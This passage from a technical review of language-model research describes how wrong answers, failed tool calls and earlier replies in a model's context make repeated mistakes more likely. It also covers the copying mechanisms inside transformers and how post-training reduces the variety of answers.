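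The planted answers also made the models' output less varied. Google's Gemma-2-9B began with an entropy of 0.86 bits over the four options (an even spread would give 2 bits). Entropy fell to 0.46 bits after two identical planted answers and to zero after ten, when the model gave the same answer every time. Someone who measured a model's entropy only late in a long conversation could therefore easily mistake the effect of a contaminated context for a fixed property of the model.

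Correct examples had a similar effect. Nam and colleagues took five programming problems and planted working solutions that used an unusual method. In one problem, the task was to decide whether a single swap can put the letters of a three-letter string in order, and the planted program listed the answer for all six possible strings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned that program exactly, and GPT-4.1 returned it with small style changes. Without an example, Claude had written between 3 and 45 different programs in 50 attempts, depending on the problem. With the example in five earlier turns, it wrote the same program all 50 times for three of the five problems. Models seem to follow earlier solutions whether or not they are correct, which is harmful when the solution is wrong.

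### Errors in earlier steps of a long task

In those experiments, the model faced the same problem again, so it could always copy an old answer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed that possibility in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99, and asked them to keep a running total. Each turn gave the model another word, and it had to look up the word's number and add it to the total.

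The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each turn by whether the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so an early error doesn't automatically make every later turn wrong. For example, if the last total in the history is 45 when it should be 40, and the next word is worth 17, then 62 counts as correct.

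Even with a perfect history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, an effect of the long context alone. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect at turn 100 with that history. But as the researchers raised the share of errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell in both large and small models. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and a history full of errors makes further errors more likely. Each turn has its own correct total, so the later errors are new ones. Context contamination can therefore make a model less accurate in general, as well as draw it back to one particular answer.

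Reasoning models did not show the effect in this experiment: the accuracy of the Qwen3 models in thinking mode stayed stable at turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not have the same benefit. The researchers offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the thinking models to pursue a correct result instead of continuing the pattern of the earlier text. The software also deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, which may make it easier for them to treat each turn separately.

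Thinking models from the same Qwen3 family lost 20 points or more on many of the tasks that Cheng and colleagues used, so reasoning does not protect a model in general. Differences between the tasks could explain this. In the running-total task, each step is easy and the earlier errors are single numbers. In Cheng and colleagues' tasks, the wrong draft is a full, plausible argument about the problem the model has to solve, and the prompt told the model to go through it step by step. Reasoning may help much more when a model can ignore the earlier mistakes than when it has to examine them. No experiment has tested this by varying the kind of error within one task.

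Sinha and colleagues also read annotators' descriptions of what went wrong in failed agent runs. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on research questions, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a text-based household game. These runs had no corrected version for comparison, so an agent that kept making mistakes might have done so with a clean history too.

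### Showing or hiding the model's first answer

In a real conversation, a model usually receives criticism along with its old answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) varied the two independently to separate their effects in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then let them keep or change their answer in a second turn. The conversation showed the first answer in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the others. The second turn also included advice from a fictitious second language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank.

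Across all conditions, Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Under opposing advice, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the advice was blank and the first answer was visible, the model never changed its answer. Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it, calculated from token probabilities, by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

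Kumaran and colleagues compared these changes with those of an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule. Suppose the model is 80% confident in answer B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says A. The adviser would say A with probability 0.3 if B were correct and 0.7 if A were correct. Confidence in B should therefore fall to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

and the ideal reasoner would keep B. With its first answer hidden, Gemma usually switched in such cases unless its initial confidence was above about 96%. It was even swayed by an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50%, whose advice is worthless when there are only two options. On average, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would allow.

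The model therefore reacted too strongly to criticism and also gave too much weight to a visible answer. With both in context, the two errors partly cancelled, and its final confidence was not far from the ideal. This complicates the explanation that models repeat mistakes because they fail to take in feedback, since the feedback had a large effect but the visible answer offset much of it. GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview also kept a visible answer more often than a hidden one.

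In a further test, the researchers asked the model which of two numbers was even, a task on which it made no mistakes, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed this planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers. It must therefore have been processing the question again, so the effect was more than blind copying. The task was very easy, however, and a model that can check easy answers may still rely on an earlier answer when checking is hard.

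### Dead ends in a search

Kumaran and colleagues interpret their result as a drive to stay consistent with an earlier commitment. Showing or hiding an answer cannot test this by itself, because hiding the answer removes both the text and the commitment. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) separated the text from the commitment in an experiment on search agents, which look for documents, open them and then answer a question. They started from the *sunk-cost* effect, the human tendency to persist with a losing course of action because of the effort already put into it.

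The researchers generated small collections of documents about fictional people and organisations. In one, the agent has to name the organisation founded by the curator of the "Norwick Trials". The correct route leads from the event to a visiting delegation, then to its leader, Dagny Hollman, and finally to Cobalt Laboratories. A wrong route starts with the organising committee and ends at Meridian Analytics, a company with no connection to the curator. They wrote ten search steps along this wrong route into the agent's context, as if the agent had already taken them, and asked it to continue.

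For comparison, the researchers wrote a neutral history of ten searches for unrelated documents in the same collection. It had the same format and number of results per search as the dead-end history, and the two lengths were within 5% of each other. An agent that did worse after the dead-end history than after the neutral one must therefore have been responding to the content rather than the length. The researchers counted an agent as having switched strategy if at least one of its later searches returned mostly documents from the right route.

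With no history, every agent switched to the right route in every collection. With the neutral history, all except Qwen3-Next still did, and Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of collections. The table shows how much less often each agent switched after the dead-end history than after the neutral one.

| Model | Fall in switching (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 | 55.3 to 70.1 |
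| GLM-5 | 17.4 | 12.4 to 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 | 10.3 to 20.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | 4.4 to 12.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 | 4.0 to 12.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 | 3.3 to 11.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 2.1 to 9.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 | 0.9 to 7.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | −1.9 to 1.9 |

Eight of the nine agents persisted with the dead end more than the length of the history could explain, though the effect was modest for most of them. The measure was lenient, because an agent could make 12 further searches and document openings, and a single search on the right route at any point counted as a switch. The agents may also have persisted for other reasons. Nobody told them that the earlier work had failed, and they might have taken a request to continue from where they left off as an instruction to stay on the same route.

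Xiao and Yu then tested whether it mattered whose work the dead end was. They turned the search steps into short notes, then told some agents that the notes were their own work so far and others that they came from a previous assistant. If agents persist because they are committed to their own work, they should abandon another assistant's dead end more readily. Xiao and Yu detected no such difference in any of the ten models. For eight of them, the results ruled out a difference of more than five points in either direction. Qwen3-Next, the agent that dead ends affected most, switched eight points *less* often when the notes were someone else's, although this could be chance.

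This is evidence against ownership as the explanation, at least for searches like these. A simpler explanation is that the failed steps influence the agent because they are in the context, no matter who took them. The wrong drafts that Cheng and colleagues used also did harm, even though many came from other models and the prompt named no author, which fits this explanation. The results on statements of opinion are less clear. When Nam and colleagues inserted the opposite view on a controversial claim, models reversed their position in 28% of replies if the view appeared as their own earlier answer and in 18% if it came from the user. The two versions also differed in wording and in the number of turns, so ownership may not explain the difference.

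In all of these comparisons, the researchers supplied the failed work as text. Xiao and Yu also ran a version in which the agents did the work themselves, while the search tool steered their first five searches towards the dead end. Many agents gave an answer before they reached a normal search. Claude Opus 5 almost always reached one, and then switched in 85% of cases, the same rate as after the planted history. The comparison is difficult for the other models because the agents that kept searching may have been the ones already doubting the trail.

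### Wrong answers and the search for evidence

An agent that can search may discover that an earlier answer was wrong, but a wrong answer in the context can also affect what it searches for. In a separate experiment, Xiao and Yu had the user name a wrong candidate and add, "I'm not sure — can you check?" This lowered accuracy by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

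The search records show that the GPT models went wrong in what they searched for. The share of Luna's searches that included the wrong candidate's name rose from 14% to 79%. Such searches mostly returned documents that supported that candidate, and Luna came across opposing evidence in only 20.5% of the collections, down from 76%. MiniMax M2.5, which lost 21.5 points, still found opposing evidence as often as before and opened it nearly as often, but frequently gave the user's answer anyway.

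The order of search results had an effect closer to classical anchoring. The researchers gave agents the same three documents on the first page of results and changed only whether the document supporting the wrong answer came before or after the one supporting the right answer. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, nine of the ten models were detectably more likely to adopt that answer, by 8 to 66 points. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, without having to search, order had a detectable effect only on Qwen3-Next.

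## Measurements of how a recorded failure changes the next words

A failed attempt in the context can make a model more likely to repeat a mistake without changing its final answer, so comparing finished answers would miss this effect. A more sensitive method is to compare the model's probability of writing the exact words of a failed action before and after the failure is added to the context. This involves no sampling, so it can detect small shifts without random noise.

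Gumaan applied it to six small models that act as agents. All six became more likely to repeat a failed call once the call and its error message were in the context.

### Corrective gain and its two parts

Let C be the context before an attempt, a the action that fails and o the error message that comes back. The *corrective gain* of the failure record is

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, o))

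where π is the model's probability of writing the action and ⊕ again means "with this appended". A positive gain means that the record made the failed action less likely, as designers of agent software intend. A negative gain means that it made repetition more likely.

The record adds two things to the context: the words of the failed action, which the model can copy, and the information that the action failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan also scored the action after a neutral message n, which acknowledges the call ("Call recorded") without any sign of whether it worked:

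copying term = log π(a | C ⊕ (a, n)) − log π(a | C)

meaning term = log π(a | C ⊕ (a, o)) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, n))

The neutral condition cancels when the two terms are added, leaving −G. A model that makes good use of error messages should have a strongly negative meaning term.

Suppose a user wants the contact details of Dana Bergmann. The correct call is `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')`, but the agent writes `find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann')`, and the tool rejects the unknown argument. The table shows how the log-probability of the wrong call changes. The starting value is invented, but the changes are close to the averages Gumaan measured.

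| Context | Log-probability of the wrong call | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | −20.0 | 2 in a billion |
| Wrong call and neutral message | −5.5 | 0.4% |
| Wrong call and error message | −2.7 | 7% |

The copying term is 14.5 nats, the meaning term 2.8 and the corrective gain −17.3.

### Results for six small models

The models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters and were all trained to follow instructions. In the main test, they worked in a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Three of them also repaired short Python programs from MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, using real error output from the Python interpreter.

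Gumaan altered correct actions by fixed rules, such as renaming an argument or reversing a comparison in a program, so that he could test every model on the same failures. Larger models make rarer and harder mistakes, so using each model's own mistakes would have mixed up the effects of size and difficulty.

The next table gives the results for tool calls. The repeat probability is the failed call's share of the total probability of four candidates: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. The last column shows how often greedy decoding would reproduce the failed call exactly, which never happened before the failure.

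| Model | Gain per token | Copying term | Meaning term | Repeat probability before | Repeat probability after | Verbatim repeats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −1.21 | 21.7 | 2.2 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −0.93 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.94 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.47 | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.92 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
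| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.71 | 11.7 | 2.2 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |
| Average | −1.03 | 14.5 | 2.8 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 19% |

The gain was negative for every model, and in at least 90% of each model's individual cases. A gain of −1.03 nats per token means that each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as probable. (This is a ratio of probabilities, although Gumaan calls it a factor in the odds.) The presence of the call alone, measured by the copying term, accounts for 83% of the total effect. In program repair, the average gain was much larger in magnitude, at −73.6 nats, because programs are longer than tool calls, but it was again close to −1 nat per token.

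The models repeated the failed call verbatim 19% of the time on average, but nearly all of these repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models. The Llama model and Qwen3-0.6B never repeated the call exactly, although its probability had risen in both.

A further control tested whether any recorded failure makes any plausible mistake more likely. For two of the models, Gumaan put a different wrong call in the context and scored the original one. The original call's log-probability was 13.7 nats lower than when the context contained that same call. The full effect for these two models was about 19 nats, so most of it depended on the particular call. The share that depended on the particular call may be even higher, because the two wrong calls shared many tokens.

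### The failed call compared with the correct one

A recorded failure does harm mainly when it raises the failed call's probability more than the correct call's. Copying raises both, because the two calls usually differ in only one argument. On average, the failed call gained 17.4 nats and the correct call 4.3, so the margin between them moved by about 13 nats in favour of the failed call.

Whether the agent then repeats its mistake depends on how far ahead the correct call was at the start. In the Dana Bergmann example, suppose the correct call starts at a log-probability of −6 and the wrong one at −20, a margin of 14 nats. After the failure, the correct call is at −1.7 and the wrong one at −2.7, so the correct call is still more likely. If the wrong call had started at −18, the same changes would have raised it to −0.7, making it more likely than the correct call.

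This explains why the corrective gain poorly predicts how often a model will repeat itself. The margin moved furthest in Qwen3-0.6B, by 17.5 nats, yet that model made no verbatim repeats. In SmolLM2-1.7B it moved by 11.6 nats, and the model repeated 27% of the failed calls. Gumaan only had enough computing power to let one model act freely, so he could not test whether models with a more negative gain get stuck more often in practice.

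The choice of failures also limits the result. Greedy decoding would not have produced any of these calls before the failure, whereas in a real retry the model has just written the failed action. *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, a follow-up, covered both kinds of failure. Recording a failed move made it more likely if the model would not have played it, but *less* likely if the model had been about to play it. Greedy decoding still repeated a large share of the second kind, because the feedback often did not lower their probability enough to change the model's first choice. This is closer to the explanation from concentrated answers than to context contamination.

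### Whether the models used the error message

Gumaan argues that the model repeats these mistakes because the harness puts the failed call back in its context, not because it misunderstands error messages. The copying term supports the claim about the harness. The meaning term gives weaker support to the claim about understanding, because a model that ignored the error message would also produce a value near zero.

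For tool calls, the meaning term was slightly positive. The error message made the failed call a little more likely than the neutral message did, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. Error messages are also longer than the neutral one, which could explain part of the difference. Padding the neutral message to the same length lowered the average only from 2.8 to 2.4 nats, although Gumaan concludes that length explains most of the difference. In program repair, the meaning term was negative. For SmolLM2-360M it was −0.7 nats, while the copying term was 71 nats. The real Python errors made that model less likely to repeat the faulty program, but this effect was only about a hundredth the size of the opposite effect of having the program in the context.

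He also compared the error message with an invented one reporting that the same call had succeeded. The models were more likely to repeat the call after the report of failure, by 0.8 nats on average. Only the smallest model was detectably less likely to repeat it after a report of failure than after a report of success. If understanding an error means changing the next action in the right direction, these models barely understood their errors. Their tendency to copy made repetition likely, and the error message did almost nothing to counteract it.

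An error message could also help by making the correct action more likely, which the meaning term does not measure. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) found such a benefit in code models of a similar size (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters). It tested 290 pairs of problem and model in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. With four further attempts from a clean context, the models solved 26. They solved only 8 with their failed program in the context, but when the prompt also contained facts from running that program, the total was again 26. When generic bullet points replaced the facts, they solved only 11. The models therefore made some use of the facts' content, but only enough to offset the harm from the failed code.

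Larger models can gain more. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) replaced raw error output in text-based games with feedback that included the location of the failure, the value found there and the permitted alternatives. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model then won 36 of 50 games instead of 14, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 29 instead of 8. Most of the gain came from the list of alternatives, which reveals part of the answer. Neither experiment measured how often the models repeated themselves.

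### Evidence on larger models

In Gumaan's tests, the effect weakens as models grow. The three SmolLM2 models had corrective gains of −23.9, −18.6 and −13.9 nats, from smallest to largest. Their copying terms fell from 21.7 to 11.7 while their meaning terms stayed between 2.2 and 2.5, so the larger models copied less but made no better use of the error. SmolLM2 is the only basis for this within-family comparison, and the effect does not consistently weaken with size across families. Qwen3-0.6B had a gain of −21.5 nats, compared with −13.9 for the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B.

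A straight line through all six results, plotted against the logarithm of model size, reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but Gumaan rejects this estimate. Leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion, and even the original estimate is more than twenty times the size of the largest model he tested. Copying might also stop shrinking at some size, or the meaning term might become strongly negative in larger models.

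None of these measurements used a large model, and nobody appears to have repeated them on one, although Gumaan estimates that doing so would take only a few hundred passes through each model. Research on related questions has mixed results. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured log-probabilities in Llama-3.1-8B after placing a true or false statement in its context. Each kind of statement also raised the probability of the other kind, sometimes by more than it raised that of the correct answer. Statements in the context can therefore still influence an 8-billion-parameter model, but these came without any report of failure.

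Two studies compare how models of different sizes respond to misleading material. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave models worked solutions to school mathematics problems in which the stated final answer conflicted with the working. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the wrong answer every time, and a 32-billion-parameter one did so about 1% of the time. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), resistance to misleading context fell slightly with size, from 27.6% in the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 24.1% in the 14-billion-parameter version, even though the larger models were much better at learning from examples. Most of the harm in that study came from misleading worked examples, which a failed attempt resembles.

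*Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) offers a possible reason for the disagreement. It studied how strongly a word's presence in the context raises its probability in the Cerebras-GPT models. Larger models were better at resisting a distracting word in meaningful text, but copied it more when the context carried no meaning. A failed tool call is meaningful, which suggests that its effect should weaken as models get larger. But the wrong drafts that Cheng and colleagues planted still lowered GPT-5's accuracy, so some form of context contamination persists in much larger models, whether or not they copy exact strings.

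### How a model copies from its context

Language models are usually transformers, which contain many *attention heads*. At each position in the text, a head assigns weights to earlier tokens and passes on information from those with the highest weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a kind of head that continues repeated patterns. If the sequence "A B" has occurred once and A occurs again, an *induction head* attends to the earlier B and raises its probability as the next token. It can find that B because another head, in an earlier layer, adds to each token a record of the token before it.

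In the Dana Bergmann example, the correct call and the failed call both begin with `find_contact(`. Once the model has written this again, an induction head attends to `contact_name`, which came next the first time, and makes it more likely. The start of a correct retry can therefore lead the model to copy the mistake. This would explain the shift in the margin, since copying raises the probability of the shared tokens in both calls but raises that of the wrong argument only in the failed one.

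Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form early in training, just as models suddenly become much better at using their context. Switching the heads off in small models removed much of that ability. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) later identified heads with the same attention pattern in models of 8 and 20 billion parameters. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, switched off the strongest induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads in total. Switching off three or more lowered the model's recall by more than 75 points when it had to recognise letter patterns from examples.

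A developer therefore can't simply remove induction heads to stop repetition, because the model also needs them to learn from examples. Doan and colleagues had more success switching off individual neurons that are especially active in repetitive text. Doing this in the middle layers reduced repetition and did little harm to pattern recognition. Induction heads are also unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that the mechanism is more complex in larger models than in the two-layer ones where researchers first worked it out. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), Mahaut and Franzon found two separate mechanisms behind repetitive output, only one of which is this kind of pattern copying.

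Each copy can also make another copy more likely. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated a sentence up to 100 times in the context of a 750-million-parameter model and measured the probability of each word. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after the first "I love". One earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. Further copies raised it again until it levelled off, even when the sentence was a string of random words. Xu and colleagues call this *self-reinforcement*. Gumaan saw the same pattern even though an error message followed every attempt. A second recorded failure of the same call added 3.3 nats to the call's log-probability, and a third added another 0.7.

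Sentences that were likely from the start reinforced themselves most strongly in Xu and colleagues' experiment. A model's own answers are usually likely from the start, so they would be especially likely to be repeated. The follow-up on games found the opposite for likely moves, but the two settings differ too much to show why.

Models also contain a mechanism that works against copying. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined one attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Given "All's fair in love and", the early layers predict "love" because it has just appeared. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour explains 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text. The head acts when earlier layers predict a word already in the context, whether or not the text calls that word a mistake,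 so it can restrain copying in general but does not respond to feedback.

Copying and suppression seem to develop separately. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested models at many points during training on unfinished sentences that name one person twice and another once. In one, Mary and John have gone shopping and John hands a drink to somebody, so the next word should be "Mary". Early in training, the models favoured the repeated name, "John", and at its lowest point a 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name only 32% of the time. The attention heads that copy the repeated name were already active, but the head that later suppresses it did almost nothing. Giving that head its fully trained weights in the early models produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that came with the rest of training.

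A request to avoid something can also have opposing effects inside a model. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word. In 40% of the cases where the model used the word anyway, the instruction had lowered its probability, but the later layers had raised it by more. In just over a quarter of the failures, naming the forbidden word had made it more likely. An instruction not to repeat a failed call could fail for either reason.

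Attention patterns in agents are consistent with copying from earlier replies. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that each token in a model's new reply attends strongly to tokens at about the same position in the model's earlier replies. Attention to those replies grew as the conversation went on, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same. The measurements average over all heads in the final layer, so they don't identify induction heads. Strong attention to a reply also doesn't prove that the reply determined what came next.

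### Internal states of Qwen3-14B

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, looked inside a larger model, Qwen3-14B, for signs that an earlier reply had affected a later one. The model received each task in pieces over several turns. The researchers replaced one of its earlier replies with "Acknowledged", replayed the rest of the conversation and compared the replacements that improved the final answer with those that made no difference.

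They first measured how much each replacement changed the model's internal state, the list of numbers that passes from one layer to the next, at the end of each later user message. Within the same conversation, helpful replacements changed it slightly more than the others did. The average difference was 0.003 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.006), on a scale where zero means the states point in the same direction. Pooling all conversations gave the opposite result, because the mix of tasks differed between the two groups.

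A larger change in state could be a by-product of a better answer, so the researchers restored the original state one layer at a time to see whether the improvement disappeared. They report this test for one task, turning tables into sentences. The pattern of effects across layers was moderately similar in two separate sets of conversations (a correlation of 0.46), but in the second set the effects in the layers chosen in advance could not be distinguished from zero.

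Helpful replacements changed how attention was spread over earlier replies when the task was to write function calls, but not in the other two tasks. When the tasks were analyzed separately, the larger change in internal state was detectable only in programming. In all three tasks, the amount of attention on a reply did not predict whether replacing it would help. This counts against using attention alone to find the replies that do harm, though a measure that combines many heads could miss the effect of a few induction heads.

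The earlier replies in these conversations were mostly partial answers to incomplete requests, and no message marked them as failures. The study therefore shows that a model's own words can affect its later internal states, but it does not show how a 14-billion-parameter model responds to being told it was wrong.

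## Comparisons of answer variety before and after post-training

A model whose answers vary little can repeat a mistake even if the failed attempt in its context has no effect on it. Several studies suggest that much of this lack of variety comes from *post-training*, the tuning that developers do after a model has learned to predict text. They compare a *base model*, which has not had this tuning, with tuned versions of it.

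Post-training often begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example replies written by people or by other models. Preference tuning and RLVR usually come later.

### How preference tuning can narrow a model's answers

Developers who tune a model with a reward model try to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward for reply y to question x, π is the tuned model and π_ref is the starting model. The second term is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over replies from the tuned model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this quantity is

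π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities to sum to one. To check this, solve the formula for r and put the result back into the first expression, which becomes β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best choice.

This policy already favours replies with high rewards. If β is 0.5 and one reply scores a point higher than another, tuning multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e², or about 7.4. This is useful when the better score goes to the better reply. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also reward something else. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so they favour typical replies over unusual ones of the same quality. The paper calls this *typicality bias* and models it by adding a term to the reward:

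r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is the real quality of the reply, and the base model's log-probability serves as a measure of how typical the text is. A positive α means that raters favour typical text. With this reward, the best policy becomes

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several replies are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. The tuned model then raises the base model's probabilities to a power above one.

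Suppose a base model gives three equally good answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that α equals β, so γ is 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The chance that two independent draws agree rises from 0.38 to 0.50. Sampling whole answers from the base model at a temperature of 0.5 would have the same effect.

The argument applies most clearly to jokes and stories, where many replies are about equally good. It applies to mistakes mainly when raters can't recognise them. If a wrong fix and a right one look equally good to raters, tuning increases the probability of the one the base model already favoured. If that was the wrong fix, a retry is more likely to repeat it.

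Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same question with equal correctness ratings and measured each reply's average log-probability per token under a base model. Raters tended to find the more probable reply more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. A reply was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated the more helpful of the pair when its advantage in probability was one standard deviation above the mean than when it was one standard deviation below.

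These estimates support a positive α, but they don't give a value for γ, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply and the test used the average per token. Probable text may also be clearer or better organised, and raters could reasonably reward that even when the replies are matched on correctness. In a second test, on four sets of preference data, five base models gave the preferred reply a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. That test did not match the replies on correctness, so it is weaker evidence of bias.

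### Asking for several answers at once

The same paper proposes a remedy that needs no further training, which is to ask the model for several replies and the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. The reasoning is that a tuned model tends to give the most likely response to any request, so a request for one joke tends to produce the same joke each time, while a request for five with probabilities tends to produce a list of different ones.

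Zhang and colleagues compared this method, *verbalized sampling*, with three others on about nine commercial and open models. They turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and scored variety from 0 (all replies alike) to 100. The table gives the average scores.

| Task | Separate requests | "Tell another" in one conversation | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
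| Poems | 11.4 | 14.9 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 57.6 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling gave the most varied replies of the four methods, but asking for a plain list worked almost as well for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all possible answers. Much of the benefit may therefore come from asking for several answers at once, with or without probabilities.

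The "tell another" column is the closest to a retry, because the earlier replies stay in the context. The new replies were more varied than separate draws, the opposite of what context contamination would produce. When Nam and colleagues left wrong answers in the context and repeated the question without comment, the models copied those answers. Asking for another joke instructs the model to write something different, which could explain the contrast. Writing another joke also doesn't require a new line of reasoning, so this result may not apply to a failed proof or program.

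Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of the calls. When they added "Do not pick 42", it answered 37 in 52% of the calls. Similarly, a user who rules out one wrong answer could keep getting the model's next most common answer if each retry started from the same context.

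They also told the model to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It chose A in all 200 calls, although it stated the correct proportions when asked to describe the distribution. Describing it was easy because the prompt contained the proportions. The prompts for 100 public-opinion questions did not, but a single description of how people would answer was still closer to the real survey results than the combined answers of 100 simulated respondents. *BehaviorBench* (2026) similarly found that models usually describe the spread of human behaviour more accurately than repeated sampling reproduces it. A tuned model can therefore still hold information about alternatives that it almost never gives as answers.

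### Loss of variety at each stage of training

If raters' preferences were the only cause of the loss of variety, variety should fall only at preference tuning. Some models fit this prediction better than others. For a 70-billion-parameter model in the Tulu 3 family, *Verbalized Sampling* reports that the variety score fell from 22.5 in the base model to 5.3 after preference tuning with DPO. Some of that loss came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before DPO. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed at about 15 throughout training.

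In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss of variety in more detail using Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy after every training stage. The "Think" models, trained to write out their reasoning before answering, and the "Instruct" models, trained to answer directly, both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The "RL-Zero" models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

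The researchers sampled 16 independent replies to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code and stories. They removed the written reasoning and measured how far apart the final answers were in meaning. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
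| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of variety happened during SFT. The 2.3 million reasoning examples used at that stage came from only two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the examples were too similar to each other, which left little variety for DPO to remove.

The Instruct line's SFT started from the Think model that had already gone through SFT, so its 38% loss of variety is the net effect of both rounds. The loss was 62% after the first round and fell to 38% after the second, which used examples from a wider range of sources. DPO was the first stage of the Instruct line's own training to reduce variety, and it removed a further 23 points.

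Reinforcement learning restored a little variety in the Think line, mostly in code and summaries, but reduced it in the Instruct line. It removed 37% of the base model's variety there on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The average effect of a stage can therefore hide a large loss on one kind of task.

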